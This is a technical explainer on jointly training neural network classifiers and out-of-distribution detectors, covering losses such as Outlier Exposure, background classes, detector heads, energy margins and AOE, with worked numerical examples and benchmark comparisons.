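# Joint training of a classifier and an out-of-distribution detector in neural networks

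## Two jobs for one network: classifying known inputs and recognising unknown ones

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of object in photographs or twenty-one kinds of spoken request. In use, it also receives inputs that belong to none of those classes, and it assigns them a class anyway. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling such inputs apart from in-distribution (ID) inputs, which belong to the known classes. Engineers can add a detector to a finished classifier or train one separately. In joint training, a single network learns classification and detection together, and the two tasks share most of its weights.

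Amazon's voice assistant Alexa must choose a domain to handle each request and recognise requests that belong to none. Kim and Kim (2018), in *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting*, trained a classifier for this on real user logs with 21 domains. "What's the weather this weekend in Orlando" belongs to Weather, and "Get me a ride to Seattle airport" to BookingAndReservations. "Oh no nothing" should be classified as out-of-domain (OOD), as should requests that no domain can serve, ungrammatical fragments and sentences that the speech recogniser has garbled. A wrong domain usually leads to a completely wrong action, so Kim and Kim limit how often the system may accept an OOD request. They treat the opposite error, rejecting a request that Alexa could have served, as less serious.

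A system that spots an unknown request can tell the user it cannot help, pass the conversation to a person, or flag a gap for its developers to fill. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe a commercial dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. Because of this volume, they kept a small classifier for most of the traffic and sent only the uncertain requests to Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model. The large model still missed many out-of-scope requests when they tested it on all the traffic. The off-the-shelf version caught 40% of them, and a fine-tuned version caught 70%.

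### Why the probabilities leave no room for "none of these"

For K known classes, the last layer of a classifier outputs K real numbers $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.07 if the correct class has the 93.6% probability and 4.07 if it has the 1.7% probability.

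The denominator runs over the known classes only, so their probabilities always add up to 100%. If a network with three animal classes is given a picture of a bottle, it must split the whole 100% among the three animals. An even split, a third each, would at least be a usable warning. But ordinary training includes no bottles, so the cross-entropy never rewards an even split on one. In practice the split is often far from even. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, noted that deep classifiers tend to give high-confidence predictions on anomalous inputs, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the same fault in modern models.

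Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Logits of 1, −2 and −3, for example, give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1. Some detectors try to use this overall level.

### Which inputs count as unknown

Most of the research uses images, usually starting with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a normal photograph of a dog is in-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats a photograph of an apple as near-OOD. The photograph shows a single object, much like the training images, but apples are not among the ten classes. A handwritten digit is far-OOD because it differs in both meaning and low-level appearance. A blurry photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, because it looks unlike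 the training images but "dog" is still the right answer. An ideal system therefore rejects the apple and the digit but still labels the blurry dog.

These boundaries are not strict. Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning for the thousand classes of ImageNet, so they sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. Resemblance also does not always make detection harder. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers of skin lesions on images with pen marks. A detector based on distances between internal features had a 31.5% higher AUROC (defined below) on red ink, which resembles a lesion, than on black ink. Anthony and colleagues count the ink images as OOD, although the ink does not change the diagnosis. Under the definitions above, this is covariate shift, and a detector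 that flags every such image rejects some that the classifier might have diagnosed correctly.

### Two probabilities to estimate

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) splits the problem into two probabilities, which most of the theory of joint training uses. The first, $p(i\mid x)$, is the probability that input x is in-distribution. The second, $p(y\mid x,i)$, is the probability of class y given that x is in-distribution. Their product is the probability that x is in-distribution and belongs to class y.

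For "Oh no nothing", $p(i\mid x)$ should be close to zero, and it hardly matters how $p(y\mid x,i)$ is distributed over the 21 domains. For a dim photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog, $p(i\mid x)$ is high, but $p(y\mid x,i)$ is split about evenly between the two classes. A standard classifier learns only from known inputs and therefore estimates only $p(y\mid x,i)$. A system that treats the classifier's low confidence as a sign of an unknown input will sometimes reject known but ambiguous inputs, such as this photograph.

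Bayes' rule gives the missing quantity. With o for out-of-distribution,

$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)}{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)+p(x\mid o)\,p(o)}$$

Suppose x is four times as likely to occur among known inputs as among unknown ones. If half of all inputs are known, $p(i\mid x)$ is 80%. If only a fifth are known, it drops to 50%. The formula also depends on $p(x\mid o)$, the distribution of unknown inputs, which nobody knows in advance. A network can therefore learn $p(i\mid x)$ only relative to a substitute for that distribution. In most joint training, the substitute is a set of training outliers, which are inputs from outside the known classes that developers collect or generate for this purpose.

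### Three ways to get a detector

A post-hoc score is a formula that engineers apply to a finished classifier. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability on the predicted class:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_y\,p(y\mid x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline, and a low value suggests an unknown input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy, here in its usual form without a temperature setting:

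$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}$$

High energy suggests an unknown input. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, so it differs between the two sets of logits above (−5.07 and −1.07), while MSP is 0.936 for both. Liu and colleagues give a real example, in which a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The two scores are related by $\log \mathrm{MSP}(x)=E(x)+\max_y f_y(x)$. Liu and colleagues argue that the top-logit term makes known and unknown inputs harder to tell apart, because known inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, and these partly cancel in the sum.

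The argument for energy has a weakness. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not determine because adding the same constant to every logit of an input leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. Only experiments can show whether that level carries useful information. More generally, how well a post-hoc score works depends on the classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 21 post-hoc detectors across 56 models and finds that many of them work best with plain training recipes and degrade with others.

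Alternatively, developers can train a separate detector and leave the classifier alone. Anthony and colleagues list detectors that reconstruct the input and flag it if the reconstruction is poor, detectors that estimate how probable the input is, and detectors that are themselves classifiers. In the separate system that Kim and Kim built for comparison, the detector runs first and passes only the requests it accepts to the domain classifier. A separate detector works even when the classifier is another company's product and can't be modified, but it requires training and running a second network, and neither network benefits from what the other has learned.

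Joint training puts both jobs into one network. In Kim and Kim's version, shared layers turn a request into a vector of 200 numbers. One output predicts the request's domain, and another predicts whether the request is in-domain. Errors on either task change the shared layers during training. Bitterwolf and colleagues do much the same for images, with K outputs for the classes and one more for $p(i\mid x)$, the probability that input $x$ is in-distribution. Other versions have no separate detection output and change only what the classifier is trained to predict on outliers.

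Joint training requires retraining the network, and usually a supply of outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, describes an explicit OOD class as close to an upper bound on what is achievable when developers know and label the unknown inputs in advance, and calls that assumption operationally demanding. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) says that training on outliers often hurts performance on the known classes. Some training-time methods use no outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of normalising the logits during training to reduce overconfidence.

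| Approach | Data | Training | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc score | Known inputs to set the threshold; for distance-based scores, also feature statistics from the training data | None | Probabilities for MSP, logits for energy, hidden layers for distance-based scores |
| Separate detector | Known inputs, often without labels; outliers for some designs | A second network | None |
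| Joint training | Labelled known inputs and, in most versions, training outliers | The whole network, from scratch or by fine-tuning | Full, including the weights |

### Measuring detection

All of these detectors end in a score and a threshold. Take MSP as the score, and let the system accept an input as known if it scores at least 0.65. Here are ten invented inputs:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
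| Five ID inputs | 0.99, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Five OOD inputs | 0.95, 0.70, 0.62, 0.40, 0.30 |

The system accepts two of the OOD inputs, those at 0.95 and 0.70. Its false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of OOD inputs that it treats as known, is therefore 40%. It also rejects the ID input at 0.60, which gives a false rejection rate of 20%. The number of errors users see depends on the mix of known and unknown requests. If 50 of 1,000 requests are unknown, then at these rates the system wrongly accepts 20 requests and wrongly rejects 190.

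AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input looks more suspicious than a random ID input, which here means scoring lower. The five OOD and five ID inputs form 25 pairs. The OOD input at 0.95 scores below one ID input, the ones at 0.70 and 0.62 score below four each, and the ones at 0.40 and 0.30 score below all five. That puts 19 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 76%, where guessing would give 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that stretching or squeezing the scores without reordering them leaves AUROC unchanged.

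FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold falls to 0.60. The system then accepts three of the five OOD inputs, and FPR95 is 60%.

FPR95 has a second definition. The one just given counts ID inputs as the "positive" group, as Liu and colleagues do. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and reports the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. In the example, catching all five OOD inputs takes a threshold above 0.95, which rejects four of the five ID inputs, so the same detector has an FPR95 of 80%. The OpenOOD benchmark switched from counting ID inputs as positive in *OpenOOD* (2022) to counting OOD inputs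 as positive in version 1.5. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers cite one another while swapping the two definitions without explanation. AUROC is the same under both definitions. Here, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted, unless otherwise noted.

A detector with a good AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold a system uses. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a post-hoc score that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, on a CIFAR-10 network. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the OOD images from Tiny ImageNet and 50.9% of those from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Its AUROC on SVHN was still 89.9%. A deployed system has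 to use the same threshold for every kind of unknown input.

Joint training can also change how the network behaves on known inputs, which takes two more measures to assess. Calibration is how closely the network's confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by its size. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 bins. In the example, suppose the classifier mislabels the ID inputs at 0.85 and 0.60. Its average confidence on the five ID inputs is 82.8% and its accuracy is 60%, so with a single bin the ECE is 22.8 percentage points.

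Misclassification detection tests whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, three right and two wrong answers make six pairs, and if the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, the AUROC is 83%. A classifier can be well calibrated and still do badly on this test. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier whose "malignant" verdicts are right 70% of the time and whose "benign" verdicts are right 80% of the time. If it assigns 70% confidence to every malignant verdict and 80% to every benign one, its calibration is close to perfect, but a doctor can't use the confidence to tell which malignant verdicts to check.

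## Choosing the outputs and the loss

Joint training requires choosing what the network outputs and what the loss penalises when the input is an outlier. We can compare the options using the earlier classifier with three animal classes and the photograph of a bottle as a training outlier. If the logits for the photograph are 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, softmax turns them into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the network classifies the bottle as a cat with high confidence.

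Four designs train on such outliers. Each adds an outlier term, weighted by λ, to the usual cross-entropy on known inputs. The designs differ in their gradients, which give the rate at which the loss rises as each output rises. Training lowers outputs with positive gradients and raises those with negative ones. For cross-entropy, the gradient on a logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. The gradients below treat the bottle's outputs as if they could change on their own, but real training changes weights that affect every other input too.

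### Flattening the class probabilities

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, left the K class outputs as they were and gave outliers a target of their own, the uniform distribution U, with probability 1/K for every class. They called the result the confidence loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

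Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over known inputs or outliers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Lee and colleagues produced their outliers with a generator trained alongside the classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the loss but used a large, diverse set of real outliers, and named this Outlier Exposure (OE). They wrote the outlier term as a cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which exceeds the divergence by the constant $\log K$ and so has the same gradient.

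For the bottle, this cross-entropy is the average of 0.07, 3.07 and 4.07, or 2.40. Its lowest possible value is log 3, or 1.10, which it reaches when all three classes have equal probability. The gradient on each logit is $p_k-1/K$, which gives +0.60 for cat, −0.29 for dog and −0.32 for horse. Training therefore lowers the cat logit and raises the other two until all three are equal. The three gradients add up to zero, so the average logit stays at 1.67. The confidence loss controls the differences between logits but does not directly set their overall level. Making the logits equal still raises the bottle's energy from −4.07 to −2.77.

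The extra term did not hurt classification in Lee and colleagues' tests, though they had worried it might. Accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, and from 80.1% to 80.6% on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They suggest using the class frequencies as the target when some classes are much more common than others, though the uniform target worked well enough on their own datasets.

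### Adding a background class

A more direct approach is to give outliers a class of their own, number K+1, in the same softmax as the others:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[-\log p(K{+}1\mid x)\big],\qquad p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

If the bottle's background logit is 0, the background class gets a probability of 1.7% and the loss is 4.08. The gradient is −0.98 on the background logit, +0.92 on cat, +0.05 on dog and +0.02 on horse. Training therefore raises the background logit and lowers the others, the cat logit most of all.

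This loss can be low even when the probabilities of the animals are uneven. If the background logit rises to 6 and nothing else changes, the background class gets 87% of the probability and the loss drops to 0.13, while cat remains twenty times as probable as dog. The loss on an outlier can be written as $\log(1+e^{-E(x)-f_{K+1}(x)})$, where E is the energy of the K class logits, so it depends only on the gap between the overall level of those logits and the background logit.

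Known inputs also train the background output, because each training photograph of a real cat pushes the background logit down for that input. The probabilities of the background class and the animal classes sum to 100%, so an unusual cat can lose probability to the background class. Software that uses the classifier must also handle the additional class. Liu and colleagues list as an advantage of their energy loss that it doesn't change the set of classes.

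### Adding a detector head

A detector head avoids this competition. The Alexa model of Kim and Kim has one, as does the image network of Bitterwolf and colleagues. The K class logits keep their own softmax, and one further output $g(x)$ passes through a sigmoid to give $p(i\mid x)=1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. The full loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x,i)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(i\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[-\log\big(1-p(i\mid x)\big)\big]$$

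The last two terms are the binary cross-entropy of the detector. If $g$ is 2 for the bottle, the detector gives it an 88% chance of being a known animal, and the loss is 2.13. The gradient is +0.88 on $g$ and zero on the three class logits. The loss can therefore be low even if the classifier still calls the bottle a cat at 94%, as long as the detector rejects it.

The two tasks affect each other only through the shared layers below. To measure this effect, Bitterwolf and colleagues scored inputs by the class probabilities alone. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 53.0% for an ordinary classifier and 29.3% for one that had shared its layers with a detector. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, it fell only from 67.6% to 67.2%. Sharing layers can make the class probabilities more informative about unknown inputs, but it does not always do so.

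A detector head can also learn from known inputs without class labels, because the second term depends only on whether an input is in-distribution. When Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels of just 10% of the known images, this design worked better than OE, which cannot directly use the other 90%.

### Separating inputs by energy

Energy fine-tuning, from Liu and colleagues, goes back to the K class outputs and trains their overall level. Ordinary cross-entropy leaves this level undetermined, so two margins pin it down:

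$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]\Big)$$

The loss penalizes known inputs whose energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The bottle's energy is −4.07, which is 2.07 below an illustrative $m_{\text{out}}$ of −2, so its squared penalty is 4.27. The gradient is +3.87 on cat, +0.19 on dog and +0.07 on horse, so training lowers all three logits until the energy reaches −2. The outlier term is then zero, whatever the class probabilities are. Subtracting 2.07 from every logit would reduce the term to zero and leave the probability of cat at 94%.

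Liu and colleagues' own margins are much further apart. According to their appendix, the best values were −23 for known inputs and −5 for outliers on CIFAR-10, and −27 and −5 on CIFAR-100. The main text swaps the two search ranges, which could mislead anyone who copies them. With an outer margin of −5, the bottle would add nothing to the loss, despite the confident wrong answer. The house-number photograph from their example, with an energy of −7.11, would add 4.45. The CIFAR-10 image beside it, at −11.19, would add about 139 because it is so far from −23. Even with their weight of 0.1, the loss initially pushes the network strongly towards larger logits on known inputs.

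Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin for the difference in energy between known inputs and outliers. The difference stabilized, but the energies kept drifting, and training was more stable with two separate margins. They found that the result depended little on the outer margin within the range they tested, but that too low an inner margin could make training difficult and hurt performance.

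### How much the choice matters

| Outlier term | Loss on the bottle | Gradient on cat, dog, horse | Gradient on the extra output | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | 2.40 | +0.60, −0.29, −0.32 | No extra output | Equal class probabilities |
| Background class, logit 0 | 4.08 | +0.92, +0.05, +0.02 | −0.98 | Fades as the background probability nears 100% |
| Detector head, logit 2 | 2.13 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.88 | Fades as $p(i\mid x)$ nears zero |
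| Energy, outer margin −2 | 4.27 | +3.87, +0.19, +0.07 | No extra output | Energy of −2 |

Each loss has its own scale and weight, so the designs have to be compared by how the trained networks perform rather than by the size of their losses. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all four designs with the same type of network and the same outliers, a large collection of photographs called OpenImages. The table gives accuracy on known images and FPR95 averaged over several kinds of unknown images. The ranges cover different ways of computing a score from the same network.

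| Design | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.2% | 53.0% | 77.2% | 67.6% |
| Confidence loss | 95.1% | 15.2% | 77.2% | 35.0% |
| Background class | 95.2% | 16.5–18.8% | 77.6% | 31.1–33.4% |
| Detector head | 95.3% | 16.0–19.6% | 77.4% | 31.9–33.1% |
| Energy margins | 94.1% | 18.6% | 73.5% | 35.9% |

All four perform much better than the ordinary classifier and fairly similarly to one another. Across five dataset combinations, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no design that was always better or worse than another. Energy looks worst here, particularly in accuracy, but they fine-tuned that network for only ten epochs (passes through the training data) and trained the others in full.

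Liu and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They fine-tuned with each loss for ten epochs and measured an average FPR95 of 3.3% for energy and 8.5% for OE on CIFAR-10, and 47.6% and 58.1% on CIFAR-100. Energy fine-tuning lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by only half a percentage point. However, they used a different set of outliers and ran each fine-tuning only once. The ranking reverses when the outliers and the training schedule change, so it is a poor reason to prefer one loss over the other.

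Newer results also leave it unclear whether OE or a background class works better. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, compared the two on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, using a different network, ResNet-18. With 200 ImageNet classes as the known classes, OE had a slightly higher AUROC on near-OOD images (84.5% against 84.2%), and the background class had a higher AUROC on far-OOD images (89.8% against 88.2%). Both designs lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 95.1% for the ordinary classifier to 94.6% with OE and 93.8% with the background class.

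Because the methods perform so similarly at detection, practical differences can decide which one to use. A company that cannot change its classifier's output format can use the confidence loss or energy margins. A company with many unlabelled requests from real users has a reason to add a detector head.

### Designs that never see an outlier

Some developers have no outliers to train on, or don't trust the ones they have to resemble what users will send, so several designs train on known inputs alone. Their detection signal has to come from something that varies among known inputs, or from a constraint on the network that happens to affect unknown inputs differently.

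**Expected mistakes.** DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, added a branch that outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1. They compare training to an exam in which a student may ask for hints at a small cost. The hint consists of mixing the correct answer into the prediction. If q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, the loss uses

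$$q'=c\,q+(1-c),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log q'-\lambda\log c$$

When c = 1, there is no hint and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy. Lowering c improves the prediction but increases the second term. Setting the derivative to zero gives the confidence that minimizes the loss, $c=\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-q)}$, capped at 1. With λ = 0.1, the best c is 1 when q is above 91%, 0.18 when q is 50%, and 0.10 when q is 10%. In the last case, the hint cuts the loss from 2.30 to 0.32.

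The branch has to output c without access to the label, so it learns to predict which inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong. This is the only source of the signal, so an unknown input gets a low c only if it has features that go with mistakes on known inputs. After training, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes, the network gets no more hints, the class comes from the ordinary outputs, and c serves only as the confidence score.

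The method therefore depends on the network continuing to make mistakes during training, which took several fixes to ensure. Large networks eventually classify every training image correctly, so DeVries and Taylor cropped, flipped and partly masked the images to keep some of them difficult. The confidence also tended to drift to 1 for every input. To stop this, they set a target for the average of −log c and adjusted λ after every update, lowering the penalty for hints when the average was below the target and raising it when the average was above. They also gave hints on only half of each batch, because otherwise the network could rely on hints instead of learning the difficult distinctions.

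With one CIFAR-10 network, the branch reduced FPR95 on a mixture of unknown images from 41.6% to 19.2%, and classification error rose slightly, from 5.3% to 5.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues later ran the published code on other networks and got weaker results. AUROC rose from 84.4% to 86.9% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 65.3% to 63.4% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When they added a term that lowered c on real outliers, AUROC reached 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and 90.6% on Tiny ImageNet, so on Tiny ImageNet, training c to reflect expected mistakes did not replace training it on outliers.

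**A divisor for the logits.** Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*, designed the Domain-Regularized Module for dialogue systems ("SLU" is spoken language understanding). It replaces the last layer of a classifier with two branches. One produces class logits $f_c$, the other a single domain logit $f_d$, and the network predicts from their quotient:

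$$f=\frac{f_c}{f_d},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log \mathrm{softmax}(f)_y+\big(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(f_d)\big)^2$$

The second term pushes the domain output towards "in-domain" for every training request, so a branch that always answered "in-domain" would satisfy it. Shen and colleagues take the detection score from $\mathrm{softmax}(f_c)$, before the division by $f_d$, rather than from the domain output. If $f_c$ is (4, 1, 0) and $f_d$ is 2, the classification loss is computed from logits of (2, 0.5, 0), which give a top probability of 74%, while the detection score is 94%.

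Shen and colleagues motivate the division by noting that the probability of a class given that a request is in-domain is roughly the probability of the class divided by the probability of being in-domain. But the module divides logits, not probabilities, so the derivation is more a motivation than a proof. If $f_d$ were the same for every request, the module would only rescale the logits by a constant. Any further benefit must come from differences in $f_d$ between requests or from changes in the layers below. Shen and colleagues favour changes in the lower layers as the explanation, and their plots show less overlap between the internal features of known and unknown requests.

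The module was tested with BERT, a pretrained language model, on CLINC, a public dataset of requests to voice assistants with 150 known intents. With the top probability as the score, the module reduced FPR95 from 22.0% to 12.9% and raised accuracy on known intents from 96.2% to 96.7%. With the paper's best score, which measures distances between features at several layers, it barely changed FPR95 (10.2% without the module and 10.1% with it). On RoBERTa, a stronger model, the module still reduced FPR95 with this score from 9.5% to 7.6%. Using a better score on an ordinary classifier therefore gives much of the improvement that the module brings to a simple score.

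**A fixed length for the logits.** Logit normalisation changes only the loss. Once a known input is correctly classified, the network can reduce ordinary cross-entropy further just by making the logits larger. If (4, 1, 0) becomes (8, 2, 0), the top probability rises from 93.6% to 99.7%, although the classes keep the same proportions. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) blames this growth for the overconfidence that makes known and unknown inputs hard to tell apart. Its remedy is to divide the logits by their length before applying softmax:

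$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\tau\,\lVert f(x)\rVert}\right)_{\!y}$$

The length of the vector in the softmax is now always 1/τ. With τ at 0.5, for example, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) both give the first class a probability of 73%. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by changing the direction of the logits. The hope is that the logits will point clearly toward one class for known inputs and less clearly for unknown ones. In the paper's example, a known image gets a confidence of 0.66 and an unknown one 0.14.

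The loss doesn't guarantee this, and the results are uneven. In Wan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, logit normalisation raised AUROC from MSP's 88.0% to 92.3% for near-OOD images and from 90.7% to 96.7% for far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100 and the 200 ImageNet classes, it again improved far-OOD detection but lowered near-OOD AUROC by 1.8 and 1.1 points. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

The designs so far look for unknown inputs near the end of the network. In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) instead attached a one-class support vector machine to each of several layers. Each one learns a boundary around the features of known inputs and treats anything outside it as possibly unknown. Training alternates between refitting these boundaries and adjusting the network so that it classifies well and its features fit the boundaries.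 The final score is the highest anomaly score from any of these layers. On one CIFAR-100 network, the average AUROC was 86.0%, compared with 72.8% for MSP. Most of the gain came from visually simple inputs such as textures and plain colours. On photographs of scenes, the method scored 72.5% and MSP 73.0%.

### The dispute over the uniform target

Researchers who train with outliers disagree about the target in the confidence loss. A uniform target trains a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks to treat all three as equally likely for an outlier such as a school bus, even though a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat. Wan and colleagues argue that this discards useful information and hurts detection, an effect they call over-softening.

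Wan and colleagues begin with the gradient $p_k-1/K$, which is largest for the highest logit, so each small step shrinks the differences between an outlier's logits. This is certain, and it is the effect Lee and colleagues intended. The disputed step is a theorem about the separation margin, which is the average MSP on known inputs minus the average MSP on unknown ones. Under the theorem, this margin cannot exceed a bound that depends on the gap between the top two logits. The bound rises with the average gap on known inputs. It falls with the average gap on unknown inputs, and falls further if that gap varies a lot across unknown inputs. Wan and colleagues conclude that shrinking the gap helps up to a point, after which the variation term makes separation worse.

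The formula does not support the second half of that conclusion. In the range that the proof assumes for outliers, both penalties get smaller as the average gap shrinks, if the variance stays the same. The gap can't be negative, so when its average is zero, its variance is zero too. For ten classes, an average gap of 2 with a variance of 1 lowers the bound by about 0.57, whereas perfectly uniform predictions lower it by 0.10, the least possible. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the margin, and showing that one target beats another would require a lower limit on performance. Uniform targets might still do harm by disturbing the shared layers and narrowing the gap on known inputs, but the theorem does not cover this.

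Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE) replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction, $q_T=\mathrm{softmax}(f(x)/T)$, where the temperature T is above 1. For the bottle, a temperature of 2 gives a target of 74%, 16% and 10%, and the gradient on the cat logit is +0.20 instead of +0.60 with the uniform target. A second theorem shows that a finite temperature shrinks the gap between the top two logits less than the uniform target, which is equivalent to an infinite temperature.

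AOE learns the temperature during training. One loss term pulls the softened target towards uniform, which favours a high temperature, and another pulls the prediction and its softened copy together, which favours a low one. In the joint version, the network's weights and the temperature change at the same time. An alternating version updates the temperature first, then holds it fixed while the weights change. There, a prediction matches its softened copy only when all its logits are equal. So if nothing else acted on the outlier, repeated steps would still end at a uniform prediction, but more slowly than with a uniform target. AOE's weaker pull on outlier predictions leaves the classification loss with more influence over the shared layers.

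These are the FPR95 results for the joint version:

| Known classes | Near-OOD: OE | Near-OOD: AOE | Far-OOD: OE | Far-OOD: AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

The gains in the abstract are slightly larger in two of the six cases because those two figures come from the alternating version. Wan and colleagues define FPR95 with ID inputs as positive, the reverse of the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol they follow. AUROC also improves in all six cases, though only from 88.30% to 88.32% for near-OOD images on CIFAR-100.

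Resemblance may not fully explain the largest gain, which was on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. Wan and colleagues also tried giving outliers random soft labels, which contain no information about resemblance. These reduced FPR95 from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's improvement. The explanation fits better on CIFAR-10, where random labels did slightly worse than uniform ones on far-OOD images. The CIFAR-100 gain also depends on the network. With a WideResNet instead of ResNet-18, OE was already at 36.3% on the same test and AOE reached 35.0%.

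On the ImageNet classes, AOE's AUROC averaged 87.4% over near and far OOD data, slightly below the 87.8% for logit normalisation, which uses no outliers. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE's advantage can shrink when the outliers have little in common with the known classes, because the softened labels are then close to uniform anyway. The experiments suggest that AOE is a reasonable variant to try where OE is already in use, particularly with outliers that resemble the known classes, but they are weaker evidence that the uniform target is a fundamental mistake.

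All of these designs require access to the network's weights. Beyond that, they differ in the data they need and in how much of an existing classifier they change:

| Design | Data beyond labelled known inputs | Change to an existing classifier | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Outliers | New loss term; same outputs | Weight λ |
| AOE | Outliers, preferably resembling known classes | New loss terms; same outputs; temperature discarded after training | Weight, starting temperature |
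| Background class | Outliers | One more class in the softmax | Weight λ |
| Detector head | Outliers; can also use unlabelled known inputs | One separate output; class outputs keep their meaning | Weight λ |
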